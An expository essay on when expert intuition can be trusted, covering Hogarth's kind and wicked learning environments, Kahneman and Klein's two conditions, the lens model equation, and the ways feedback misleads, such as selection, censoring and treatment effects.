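# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments and When Expert Intuition Can Be Trusted

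## What skilled intuition is and the two conditions for it

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in 2001, while trying to work out when people's intuitions are likely to be accurate. In a kind environment, the experience a person learns from matches the cases where they will later apply the lesson, apart from random error. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or systematically misleading, so experience teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth illustrated wicked environments with a story that the medical author Lewis Thomas told about a New York hospital in the early twentieth century.

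A physician there was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues, without washing his hands, before making his forecasts. The patients he picked out did fall ill. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) quotes Thomas's verdict that the physician was "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the cook who had spread the disease through New York households.

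By ordinary standards, this man was well placed to learn. He saw many patients, made definite predictions about them and then found out what happened to them, which psychologists call outcome feedback. This feedback confirmed his predictions every time, but it was worthless because his own fingers had caused the outcomes. Long practice with outcome feedback is therefore not enough to make an intuition trustworthy. To see what else is needed, we need to know what a good intuition is.

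### Intuition as recognition

In this field, an intuition is a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the evidence that prompted it. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, gave the most influential explanation of how such a judgment can be right. A situation provides a cue, a piece of available information that may bear on the outcome. The cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, which supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote in 1992, in a passage that Kahneman and Klein both endorse in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill relies on recognition, as anyone does when noticing that a friend looks tired, or as a small child does when telling a dog from a cat. The cues must exist even though the child cannot say what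 they are.

The early evidence came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how deeply they searched. The masters were good at finding the right moves to analyse, while weaker players spent their time on bad ones. De Groot also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. From middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 back on the right squares after one look, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with positions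 from real games.

A better general memory cannot explain that result. Chase and Simon proposed that the master sees familiar groups of four or five pieces where a beginner sees single ones, and that this rapid perception of the board produces promising moves. They studied only three players, but their findings agree closely with de Groot's.

Kahneman and Klein credit Chase and Simon with estimating that a master needs 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which strong players take about a decade of serious play to acquire. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, describe the usual figure of 50,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate, roughly the size of a college-educated person's vocabulary. The psychologist Dennis Holding had argued that half that number or fewer might be enough if players use the same stored pattern for White's pieces and Black's, and for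 the same arrangement in different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing players mirror images of real positions, which preserve every relation of attack and defence but put the pieces on different squares. Players recalled the mirrored positions less well, which suggests that they store particular patterns on particular squares and so favours the larger figure.

However, chess skill may involve more than recognition. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* reports that Lane and Chang tested 79 players and found that those who knew more about openings and strategy remembered positions better, even after accounting for how much each had played.

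Fire officers have to act faster than most chess players, and with lives at stake. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 of them for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). The officers had 23 years' experience on average and described difficult incidents they had handled. The interviews covered 156 moments at which the officer could have acted differently. The researchers had hypothesised that commanders under pressure would choose between only two options, but they found signs of an officer comparing options at all in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. In over 80 per cent, the officer recognised the situation as a typical one and knew the usual response. Most of the officers did not feel they had been making decisions.

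In one of these incidents, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water where the fire seemed to be, at the rear. The water did not have the expected effect, and the house was getting intensely hot and very quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers' explanation is that he responded to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which fit a consistent pattern in an ordinary house fire.

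When the option they recognised looked doubtful, commanders imagined carrying it out. One of them had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from the metal supports of a highway sign. He pictured his crew fitting the standard harness, realised that moving her into position for it would endanger her and them, and rejected it. He rejected a second standard device for much the same reason, then tried and failed to think of a simple way to adapt it. Finally he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, and sent for one. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side. Klein and his co-authors named this process the recognition-primed decision. The expert recognises a situation, mentally simulates the obvious response, and then carries it out, modifies it or moves to the next one.

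The rescue belt was too large for the woman, and she slipped through it and fell, but luckily a second crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. Klein and colleagues wanted to know how officers decide, and they state that they were not concerned with whether the decisions were correct. They also relied on the officers' memories. Their study is good evidence that experienced commanders work by recognition, but much weaker evidence that they are usually right.

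Like the typhoid physician, nurses in neonatal intensive care predict an illness before its obvious symptoms appear. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 on nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Kahneman and Klein report that the researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a set of cues, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up project confirmed the findings at a different hospital and used them to develop a training programme.

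Militello (1995) used similar interviews in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the infants who develop it. Its early signs are hard to interpret because nearly all of them are likely to appear at some point during any infant's stay on the unit. Experienced nurses looked for combinations of signs. One or two digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made them more alert. When they saw two or more digestive signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually went to a doctor or the nurse in charge.

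These interviews are better evidence of what nurses look at than of how often they are right. The evidence on accuracy comes from adult wards, where Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses to record how worried they were about each patient. The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the nurses' scores confirmed 380 of these deteriorations, or 77 per cent. The rate was 79 per cent for nurses with more than a year's experience and 68 per cent for newer ones.

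Strong worry also predicted a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, but worried nurses almost always called a doctor or other clinician, and the call may have helped bring about the transfer. This problem affects the reviewers' verdicts less, but those verdicts cover mainly the patients whom nurses had flagged, so they give little idea of how many cases the nurses missed. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also could not tell how much of the nurses' accuracy came from intuition and how much from deliberate analysis.

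### How an admirer and a sceptic of expertise came to agree

Gary Klein's work on fire officers helped to found naturalistic decision making, a school of research that studies experienced people in their own workplaces to find out what they know. The school formed at a meeting of about 30 researchers in 1989. It was also a response to an expert failure. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the US Navy responded by funding research on decisions under stress.

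Daniel Kahneman came from the opposite camp, heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that often replaces a hard question with an easier one. Researchers in this tradition trace their scepticism to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found in 1954 that simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted better than clinicians did. In the tradition's first study, in 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked sophisticated researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, questions about sample size. The researchers followed their intuitions and chose badly, although they knew the rules that would have given them the right answer.

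Another example from this tradition is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball's price seems to be 10 cents, and about half the students at leading American universities give that answer, but the correct answer is 5 cents. An intuition like this comes as quickly as a chess master's, but it isn't based on practice at the task.

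Klein and Kahneman found that much of their disagreement came from studying different kinds of intuition. Klein's colleagues had mostly studied intuitions that develop through long experience, while Kahneman's had mostly studied intuitions that come from mental shortcuts. The two groups also measured experts against different standards. Naturalistic researchers like Klein usually count people as experts if their peers recognise them as the best in the profession, whereas sceptics like Kahneman compare a professional with the best available formula. An experienced clinician may well do better than a novice but worse than the formula, so the two camps can judge the same person differently and both be right.

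Kahneman and Klein worked on the problem for several years and subtitled their joint paper "A Failure to Disagree", but they still differed on some points. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Klein said that executives' intuitions about strategy are worth listening to, even though strategic decisions are not highly predictable. Kahneman was wary of any expert's intuition except on matters the expert had dealt with many times before.

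### The two conditions

They did agree on two conditions, which follow from Simon's account. People can recognise a situation correctly only if it offers cues that are associated with the outcome and they have had the chance to learn those cues.

The environment must therefore be regular enough, which for Kahneman and Klein means that there are stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions. They call this property validity. It amounts to predictability, or how closely the best possible rule could forecast the outcome from the available cues. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives some early sign, and so does an infant developing an infection. Public information is unlikely to offer a comparable sign that a share will do well, because the price would already reflect it. An environment can be predictable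 in this sense and still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but the ability to spot favourable bets improves with play.

The judge must also have an adequate opportunity to learn these regularities through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed depends on the task. Chess masters may need 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats with far less. Militello was surprised to find few differences between nurses with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care and nurses with an average of two, and suggested that two years might be enough. The less experienced group had only five nurses, so this evidence is weak.

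Regularity is not much use without the opportunity to learn it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the structure's heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. The building will still follow regular patterns, but no crew has practised on one like it. The fire study included a similar incident, a blaze at an oil pumping station that took about a week to contain and was outside the local crews' experience. Officers there deliberated far more than in the other incidents, mostly in groups, and eventually called in consultants.

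James Shanteau's 1992 review gives the two conditions some broader support. Shanteau found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and accountants, for instance, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback were among the features that set the successful fields apart. However, Shanteau looked for these features after sorting the professions, so the pattern gives good support to the hypothesis that they matter but doesn't really test it.

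Meeting both conditions makes skill possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn their trade but still overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Talent also matters. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters could appreciate only after someone led them through the position. The type of practice, motivation and the ability to regulate one's own learning matter as well. There is therefore good reason to distrust an expert's hunch if either condition is absent, but even when both are present, one still has to consider whether that particular expert has acquired the skill.

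### Unpredictable tasks and wicked environments

The typhoid physician failed because his feedback was false. The disease itself was predictable enough that a doctor with clean hands could have learned something about its early signs. Long-range political forecasting is difficult for a different reason. Kahneman and Klein believe that large-scale history is too complex to foresee, and they ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Even a forecaster who received prompt and accurate results would learn little from them.

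Popular accounts often treat these two problems as one. David Epstein's *Range* (2019), which brought Hogarth's terms to a wide readership, describes wicked domains as ones where rules may be unclear, patterns may not repeat, and feedback may be late or inaccurate. In the six-case scheme that Hogarth and colleagues use, an environment is wicked only if there is a systematic mismatch between what people learn from and what they later judge, so random error alone does not make it wicked. A kind environment with a great deal of noise can therefore allow worse predictions than a mildly wicked one.

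If the only trouble is random error, more cases will tend to bring an attentive judge closer to the truth, including the truth that the cues are weak. An unpredictable task can still produce false confidence, since some people will succeed by luck, but a longer record tends to show that they were lucky. If the mismatch is systematic, more cases may not help at all, since each new patient whose tongue the physician felt was likely to confirm his theory.

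Kahneman and Klein observe that people normally find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, except where the feedback misleads them. Correcting the feedback can therefore help a judge in a wicked environment learn these cues, but only if the task has regularities to learn.

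## How the predictability of a task limits any judge

Even with good feedback, a judge can learn only as much about an outcome as the cues reveal. Psychologists measure that limit with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik based on an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider and developed to study visual perception. We cannot perceive an object's distance directly, so we infer it from imperfect signs such as how clear the object looks. Brunswik thought errors come partly from the observer but more fundamentally from the unreliable link between the signs and the object. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists, and researchers have since used it to study doctors, teachers and weather forecasters.

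### Cues between the judge and the outcome

*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as having two symmetrical halves. The outcome the judge wants to know, such as the grades an applicant will get at university, is on one side, and the judgment is on the other. The cues, such as the applicant's school grades and admissions test score, lie between them, like a lens through which the judge looks at the outcome. Each cue has a relationship with the outcome, which doesn't depend on the judge, and another with the judgment, which reflects how the judge uses the cue. An admissions officer may rely heavily on a cue that predicts very little.

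In Hammond's study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond correlated each psychologist's estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no agreement. The median correlation was 0.47. That figure alone does not show whether the psychologists misread the inkblot responses or whether the responses contain little information about IQ.

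Researchers separate these possibilities by fitting two linear models to the same cases. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. The first model predicts the outcomes from the cues as closely as possible, and the second predicts the judge's answers from the same cues. If school grades should count twice as much as the test score but the admissions officer treats them equally, researchers can see this by comparing the weights in the two models.

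### The lens model equation

The psychologist Ledyard Tucker gave the equation its standard form in 1964:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Accuracy here means the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. Correlation ignores constant errors, so adding five degrees to every temperature forecast would not lower a forecaster's score.

Re, the predictability of the task, is the correlation between the outcomes and the first model's predictions. Rs, the judge's consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and the second model's predictions. Rs is 1 for a judge who applies the same weights in every case and lower for one whose weights shift with mood or tiredness. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and it measures how closely the judge's weights match the best ones. C is the correlation between the two models' errors, which are the parts of the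 outcomes and judgments that the models don't explain.

If C is zero, the equation's second term is zero and accuracy is G × Re × Rs. A judge with good weights (G = 0.9) and fair consistency (Rs = 0.8) will then have an accuracy of about 0.58 on a task with predictability of 0.8 (Re = 0.8), but only about 0.22 on a task with predictability of 0.3.

| Judge | Accuracy when Re = 0.8 | Accuracy when Re = 0.3 |
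|---|---|---|
| G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8, C = 0 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Ideal weights and perfect consistency (G = 1, Rs = 1) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8, C = 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Neither G nor Rs can exceed 1, so a judge who combines the recorded cues linearly cannot exceed an accuracy of Re, no matter how long they train. Unpredictability also narrows the gap between good judges and ideal ones. In the example, perfecting the judge's weights and consistency adds 0.22 to accuracy in the predictable task but only 0.08 in the unpredictable one.

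The equation also explains Lewis Goldberg's finding that a linear model of a judge can predict better than the judge, because the model applies the judge's own weights with perfect consistency.

A positive C can lift a judge above this ceiling. Suppose an admissions officer notices something in applicants' essays that predicts their later grades, but the researchers recorded only school grades and test scores. The officer's judgments will differ from the model of the officer in the same cases where the outcomes differ from the model of the world. With C at 0.3, the judge in the table reaches 0.39 in the unpredictable task, more than any linear combination of the recorded cues could achieve. The same C adds less in the predictable task, because the recorded cues leave less unexplained.

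### What judges achieve across many tasks

Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's published meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), pooled about five decades of lens model research, covering 249 task environments from 86 papers. An earlier version (2007), based on 259 environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgments, gives an average accuracy of 0.55. Predictability averaged 0.79, consistency 0.80, the match of weights 0.81 and C only 0.05. A typical judge was therefore much less accurate than the best linear rule using the same cues, and even that rule predicted outcomes imperfectly.

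In these studies, accuracy depended more on the judge than on the task. Accuracy correlated 0.77 with the match of weights and 0.52 with consistency, but only 0.40 with predictability. These correlations are compatible with a ceiling set by Re, because the judges mostly performed below it and most of the tasks were fairly predictable. About four-fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, where the experimenter often decides how much noise to include.

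Predictability had almost no correlation with the match of weights, so on average people found the right weights about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. This supports the distinction between an unpredictable task and a wicked environment. Noise made judgments less accurate even when people had the right weights, but there is little sign here that it led people to learn the wrong weights. The number of cues made more difference to the match, which averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Every field study had more than three cues.

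Experience before the study made little difference. Experts' accuracy averaged 0.49 and novices' 0.56, but the gap was not statistically significant, and the experts' tasks were somewhat less predictable. After allowing for such differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues. Practice within an experiment did help, raising accuracy by 0.18 over an average of 103 trials.

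Those learning trials may make everyday judgment look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) found a lower average accuracy of 0.42 across 43 tasks. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left out studies that gave judges feedback, on the grounds that managers and doctors often get little of it at work. Accuracy averaged 0.39 across the remaining 49 tasks.

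They then corrected for flaws in the studies, including unreliable measurement, which tends to weaken correlations. This raised average accuracy to 0.45, predictability from 0.73 to 0.81, consistency from 0.77 to 0.85 and the match of weights from 0.63 to 0.77. However, part of the correction treats a judge's failure to give the same answer twice as measurement error. Patients are affected by whatever answer the doctor gives that day, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to how well judges perform in practice.

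The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, two expert weather forecasters and two students predicted temperatures with a correlation of 0.96, and rain and snow with correlations between 0.71 and 0.74. Three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgments had a correlation of about zero with how long the patients survived. When 38 professional analysts predicted returns on shares, the correlation was 0.12. We can therefore infer little from a forecaster's record on temperature about how well the same person would do at another task.

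### Learning from noisy results

In a typical cue-learning experiment, people look at a few cues, predict a number, see the right answer and go on to the next case. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on such learning. In one experiment, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 cases with three cues each. Their accuracy reached about 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the best linear rule. People can therefore learn a good deal from results alone when there are few cues, the answers come immediately and the task is fairly predictable.

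Results are harder to interpret when the task is noisy. With an Re of 0.3, the best linear rule explains only 9 per cent of the variation in outcomes. A learner who has found that rule will still make large errors, and cannot tell from a single error whether the rule was wrong or the error was due to chance. Someone who expects a correct rule to fit every case will give up a good rule for a worse one, then abandon that one too, and their judgments will become less consistent as the weights keep changing.

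Some evidence suggests that people look for patterns in random events. Suppose that one of two events happens at random 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always predicts it will be right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who predicts it in only 70 per cent of cases will be right 58 per cent of the time. Most people in such experiments do not settle on always predicting the likelier event. Peterson and Ulehla suspected that people were looking for patterns in the sequence, so they had 21 participants generate the events by throwing a die, which made a hidden pattern implausible. These participants chose the best strategy more often than 21 others who saw a prearranged sequence.

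Warning people about noise seems to do little. *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks* (Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, 1978) reports four single-cue experiments in which people did not adopt statistical strategies when told that the relationship between the cue and the outcome was probabilistic. Instructions to use such strategies did not improve their performance either, and Brehmer and Kuylenstierna concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry them out. In *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks* (1980), they gave tasks a subject matter that participants associated with uncertain relationships, but this did not change participants' general approach.

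Revising a rule after a surprise is sometimes the right response. In another experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues. Halfway through, the most important cue and the worthless one swapped roles. The nurses had ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the change they did not do so again until the third block of 20. A judge who never reacted to errors would have missed the change, but in a noisy task a real change can look like a run of bad luck for some time.

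It is less clear whether noise generally makes people less consistent. Berndt Brehmer reported in 1976 that judges were more consistent in more predictable tasks, both in the field and in the laboratory. With far more data, Karelaia and Hogarth found a correlation of 0.52 between predictability and consistency in field studies, but no such relationship in laboratory studies. The field result could also have another cause. When the recorded cues predict poorly, a sensible judge may turn to other cues, and this will show up as inconsistency in the linear model.

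If noise does reduce consistency, it lowers accuracy in two ways. In the earlier example, lowering Re from 0.8 to 0.3 cut accuracy to 0.22. If the judge's consistency also fell from 0.8 to 0.6, accuracy would drop further, to 0.16.

One way to address the problem is to tell learners how the cues relate to the outcome. Todd and Hammond tested this with 72 students who had to estimate a number from the size of a circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group saw the correct number after each estimate. A second group could compare the weight they gave each cue with its true relationship to the number, and a third received both kinds of feedback. The comparison helped more than seeing the correct numbers, and receiving both helped no more than the comparison alone. In Newton's study of predicting students' grades from four cues, accuracy also improved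 significantly in the groups that learned how strongly each cue was related to grades.

This is probably because each result mixes the effects of all the cues with chance, and the learner has to rely on memory of many cases to separate them. A learner who is told the true weights gets figures calculated from many cases, in which much of the chance variation has already averaged out.

The wider evidence supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. In their meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth measured the judge's own contribution to accuracy by multiplying the match of weights by consistency. This measure rose by an average of 0.35 when learners received information about the task and 0.17 when they received outcome feedback. The first group started from a lower level and so had more room to improve, but the advantage of task information remained after adjusting for this. The advantage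 did not appear reliably in accuracy itself. The analysis found no evidence that outcome feedback improved learning, although earlier studies had found it useful in simple tasks with two cues. In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane reported that outcome feedback could be harmful when the task was uncertain.

Task information also takes effort to collect. Someone has to record the cues and outcomes for enough cases to work out the right weights before anyone can give them to a judge.

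### What the linear models miss

Many outcomes do not follow a linear rule. A drug might work at a moderate dose and fail at low and high ones. The dose would then determine the outcome, but a linear model might show no relationship. Hammond and Summers gave 30 people a task with one linear and one non-linear cue. Someone who used both cues correctly could have predicted the outcome perfectly. The participants got better at using the non-linear cue, so a linear model would have understated both how predictable the task was and how much people could learn from it.

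Experts may also respond to combinations of signs, as Militello's experienced nurses did. A linear model, which gives each sign a fixed weight regardless of the others, would miss part of their judgment. Judges may substitute one cue for another, as when a doctor relies on a second test because the first is unavailable. In a linear model this appears as inconsistency, even if it is good practice.

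C gives some idea of how much the models leave out. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, it averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to pick out or assess the cues themselves than when the experimenter supplied the values. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who did this themselves reached an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for those who were given the cues. These comparisons involve different tasks, and only 27 environments had experts and only 27 had self-assessed cues of this kind. But they suggest that a study that supplies a short list of cues can underrate an expert who normally decides what to look at.

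Re therefore measures predictability only relative to the recorded cues and the form of the model. A low value may mean that the outcome is close to random, or that the model omits useful cues or has the wrong form. For instance, a model of infant infection built only from published signs would have left out some of the cues used by the nurses in Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study, so its Re could have understated how predictable infection was. The case that an outcome is truly unpredictable is much stronger when many people have searched hard for better cues and found none.

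## How feedback can teach the wrong lesson

People can also fail at a highly predictable task if the cases they learn from differ systematically from the ones they later judge. Hogarth at first described this problem in terms of feedback alone. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), he calls an environment kind when people receive accurate and timely feedback, and wicked when feedback is lacking or misleading.

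By 2015 the definition of a wicked environment had widened. Hogarth and colleagues compare a learning setting, where a person gains experience, with a target setting, where the person uses that experience to predict or choose. A systematic mismatch between the two makes the environment wicked, even if the feedback was sound.

### The six cases

Their example is a personnel manager who uses a test to select job applicants. The learning setting consists of past applicants' test scores and their later performance at work, and the target setting consists of current applicants.

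| Case | How the two settings compare | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | The firm doesn't hire low scorers, so the manager never sees how they would have performed |
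| D (wicked) | The learning setting includes cases that no longer occur in the target setting | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know |
| E (wicked) | The settings overlap but differ systematically | The people hired get excellent mentors, who raise their performance |
| F (wicked) | The settings have nothing in common | The manager judges applicants by their looks, which have no bearing on performance |

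Case B is a kind environment no matter how weakly the test predicts performance. If test scores correlate only 0.3 with performance, a manager with full records for every applicant will still make many wrong predictions, but can use those records to get an unbiased estimate of how weak the test is.

Hogarth and colleagues also call a kind environment a necessary condition for accurate inference, which seems too strong. In case C, a manager who has seen only high scorers may assume that performance keeps falling steadily as scores fall. This assumption may well be right, although the manager's experience cannot confirm it.

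Case D shows most clearly how the definition has widened. In the example, the local university lowers its admission standards, so its graduates no longer include highly qualified candidates. The manager's past feedback could have been prompt, complete and accurate, which would make the environment kind by the 2002 definition, but it describes candidates who no longer apply. But change alone does not make an environment wicked. People can learn to predict the seasons because their past experience includes the pattern of change.

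Case F fits the scheme less well. Accurate records would show no relationship between looks and performance, and a manager who saw them and still relied on looks would be to blame for the resulting errors. It makes more sense to call case F wicked only when something hides the fact that looks don't predict performance.

### How the mismatches arise

A firm finds out how well its employees do but rarely how the applicants it rejected would have done. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain why this makes it hard for managers to evaluate their own hiring methods. To learn whether a degree from an elite university predicts success at work, a manager has to compare people with and without one. If the firm hires only elite graduates, the manager may see many of them succeed without knowing whether other applicants would have done just as well.

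Failures can disappear from view without anyone choosing to exclude them. Entrepreneurs whose businesses have closed are harder to find than those whose businesses are still running, and this survivorship bias may lead people to overestimate a new business's chance of success. Observers can create a similar problem by choosing which cases to examine. Journalists who study only successful companies might notice that most of them took bold risks but miss the bankrupt companies that took the same risks.

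Censoring is a subtler problem, because the judge sees every case but only part of some outcomes. A shop manager with unsold stock knows exactly how many customers wanted the product. If the stock sells out, the manager knows only that demand was at least that high. Suppose monthly demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units, and the shop stocks 100. Sales will be 80, 100 or 100, averaging about 93, although demand averages 100. If the manager mistakes average sales for average demand and orders 93 units a month, average sales will fall to about 89, which seems to justify an even smaller order.

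Larrick and Feiler report experiments in which people underestimated demand in this way despite training in supply chain management and incentives to be accurate. Managers can underestimate their staff in the same way, because they notice when an employee falls short on a task but seldom learn how much more an employee who completes it could have done.

In other cases, a bad experience stops people from collecting more evidence. Suppose 100 managers each try a new process that works half the time. About 50 see it fail, abandon it and go on believing that it doesn't work. The others see it succeed, keep using it and gradually learn that it works only half the time. On average, the 100 managers end up thinking the process is worse than it is.

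Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. The usual explanation is that they dislike uncertainty, but ordinary learning can produce the same behaviour. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who choose a disappointing option less often but do not give it up. Because they still collect less evidence about options they underrate, these errors are harder to correct.

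A judge's own actions can also change the outcome. The typhoid physician is an extreme example of such a treatment effect, but Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe a more ordinary one. A waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip well, so he gives them better service. If better service earns bigger tips, his predictions will come true even if he has no such ability. To test his ability, he would have to give good service to some of the customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some of those he expects to tip well.

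Hogarth gives a similar example from social life. You smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you conclude that this person likes you. If you had not smiled, the acquaintance might not have either, and you would have thought the person liked you less.

### What delay does

Delay can cause several of these problems at once. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on business expertise, quotes a passage about emergency room doctors from Hogarth's 2001 book. Patients with minor problems go home and see their own doctors for any further care, while patients with serious problems move to another ward. Either way, the emergency doctor sees what happens in the first few hours and rarely learns how the case ended.

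A doctor who learns the final result may still draw the wrong lesson from it. Larrick and Feiler point out that later treatment and the patient's own behaviour also affect the result, so a good recovery may be weak evidence about the first diagnosis. The patients who come back may also differ from those who don't. The doctor will underestimate how well a treatment works if patients return mainly when it has failed, and overestimate it if dissatisfied patients go elsewhere.

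The effect of these other causes depends on whether they are related to the original judgment. If patients recover faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the doctor's judgment, the delay only adds noise, as in case B. But if the wards give more intensive care to patients the doctor judged gravely ill, the judgment has influenced the outcome, as in case E. A patient the doctor correctly judged to be in danger may recover because of that care, and the diagnosis will then look like a false alarm.

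Hogarth also notes that emergency doctors often cannot tell whether a task tolerates errors (lenient) or requires accuracy (exacting). Antibiotics can treat many conditions, so a patient may recover even if the doctor has misidentified the illness. Diagnosing shortness of breath is more exacting because it can be a symptom of many conditions, some minor and some life-threatening. A doctor who sees mostly lenient cases could become confident without becoming good at diagnosis.

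### How poor judgment earns good feedback

These distortions can also combine. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people are so confident in their judgment when research had found it unreliable. They considered tasks in which someone uses a judgment to choose between actions and later evaluates that judgment by the outcome. In their model, confidence depends on how much experience the judge has and on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback.

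The model's starting point is that people usually see what happens only after a favourable judgment. They also tend not to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Einhorn and Hogarth also cite experiments by William Estes, who showed people simulated opinion polls and found that they remembered outcomes as frequencies, not probabilities. To turn a frequency into a probability, people have to pay attention to the times the event did not happen, which puts an extra burden on memory. A manager might therefore remember many successful hires without a clear idea of what proportion of all hires succeeded.

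Even an accurate success rate can mislead. Suppose half of the applicants for a job would succeed in it without help. A manager hires 100 but chooses no better than chance, so about 50 of them would succeed unaided. The firm then gives each new employee an excellent mentor, and 30 who would otherwise have failed succeed. The manager sees 80 successes in 100 and concludes that the selection method works.

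Of the 900 rejected applicants, 450 would have succeeded without any help, but the manager never finds this out. Overall, the manager was right about 500 of the 1,000 applicants, no better than tossing a coin.

The success rate among employees depends on several things besides the manager's judgment, including the base rate (the proportion of all applicants who would succeed) and the selection ratio (the proportion the firm hires). The following table keeps the base rate at 50 per cent and assumes that mentoring always rescues 60 per cent of likely failures.

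| Manager's judgment | People hired | Would succeed unaided | Success rate the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, no mentoring | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Chance, with mentoring | 100 | 50 | 80% |
| Better than chance, with mentoring | 100 | 60 | 84% |
| Worse than chance, with mentoring | 100 | 40 | 76% |
| Perfect, no mentoring | 600 | 500 | 83% |

Before mentoring, a manager with some skill has 20 more successful hires than a manager who is worse than chance. After mentoring, the gap is only eight, and both managers would probably be pleased with their results. A perfect judge who has to fill 600 posts must hire at least 100 people who will fail, so sees almost the same success rate as someone who chooses 100 people at random and mentors them.

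Tracing the rejected applicants would not be enough to correct the error. If the manager found that half of them had succeeded in similar jobs elsewhere, the 80 per cent success rate among the people hired would look like strong evidence of skill. To separate the effect of selection from that of mentoring, the firm would have to hire some of the people the manager wanted to reject and give them the same mentors, and about 80 per cent of them would succeed too.

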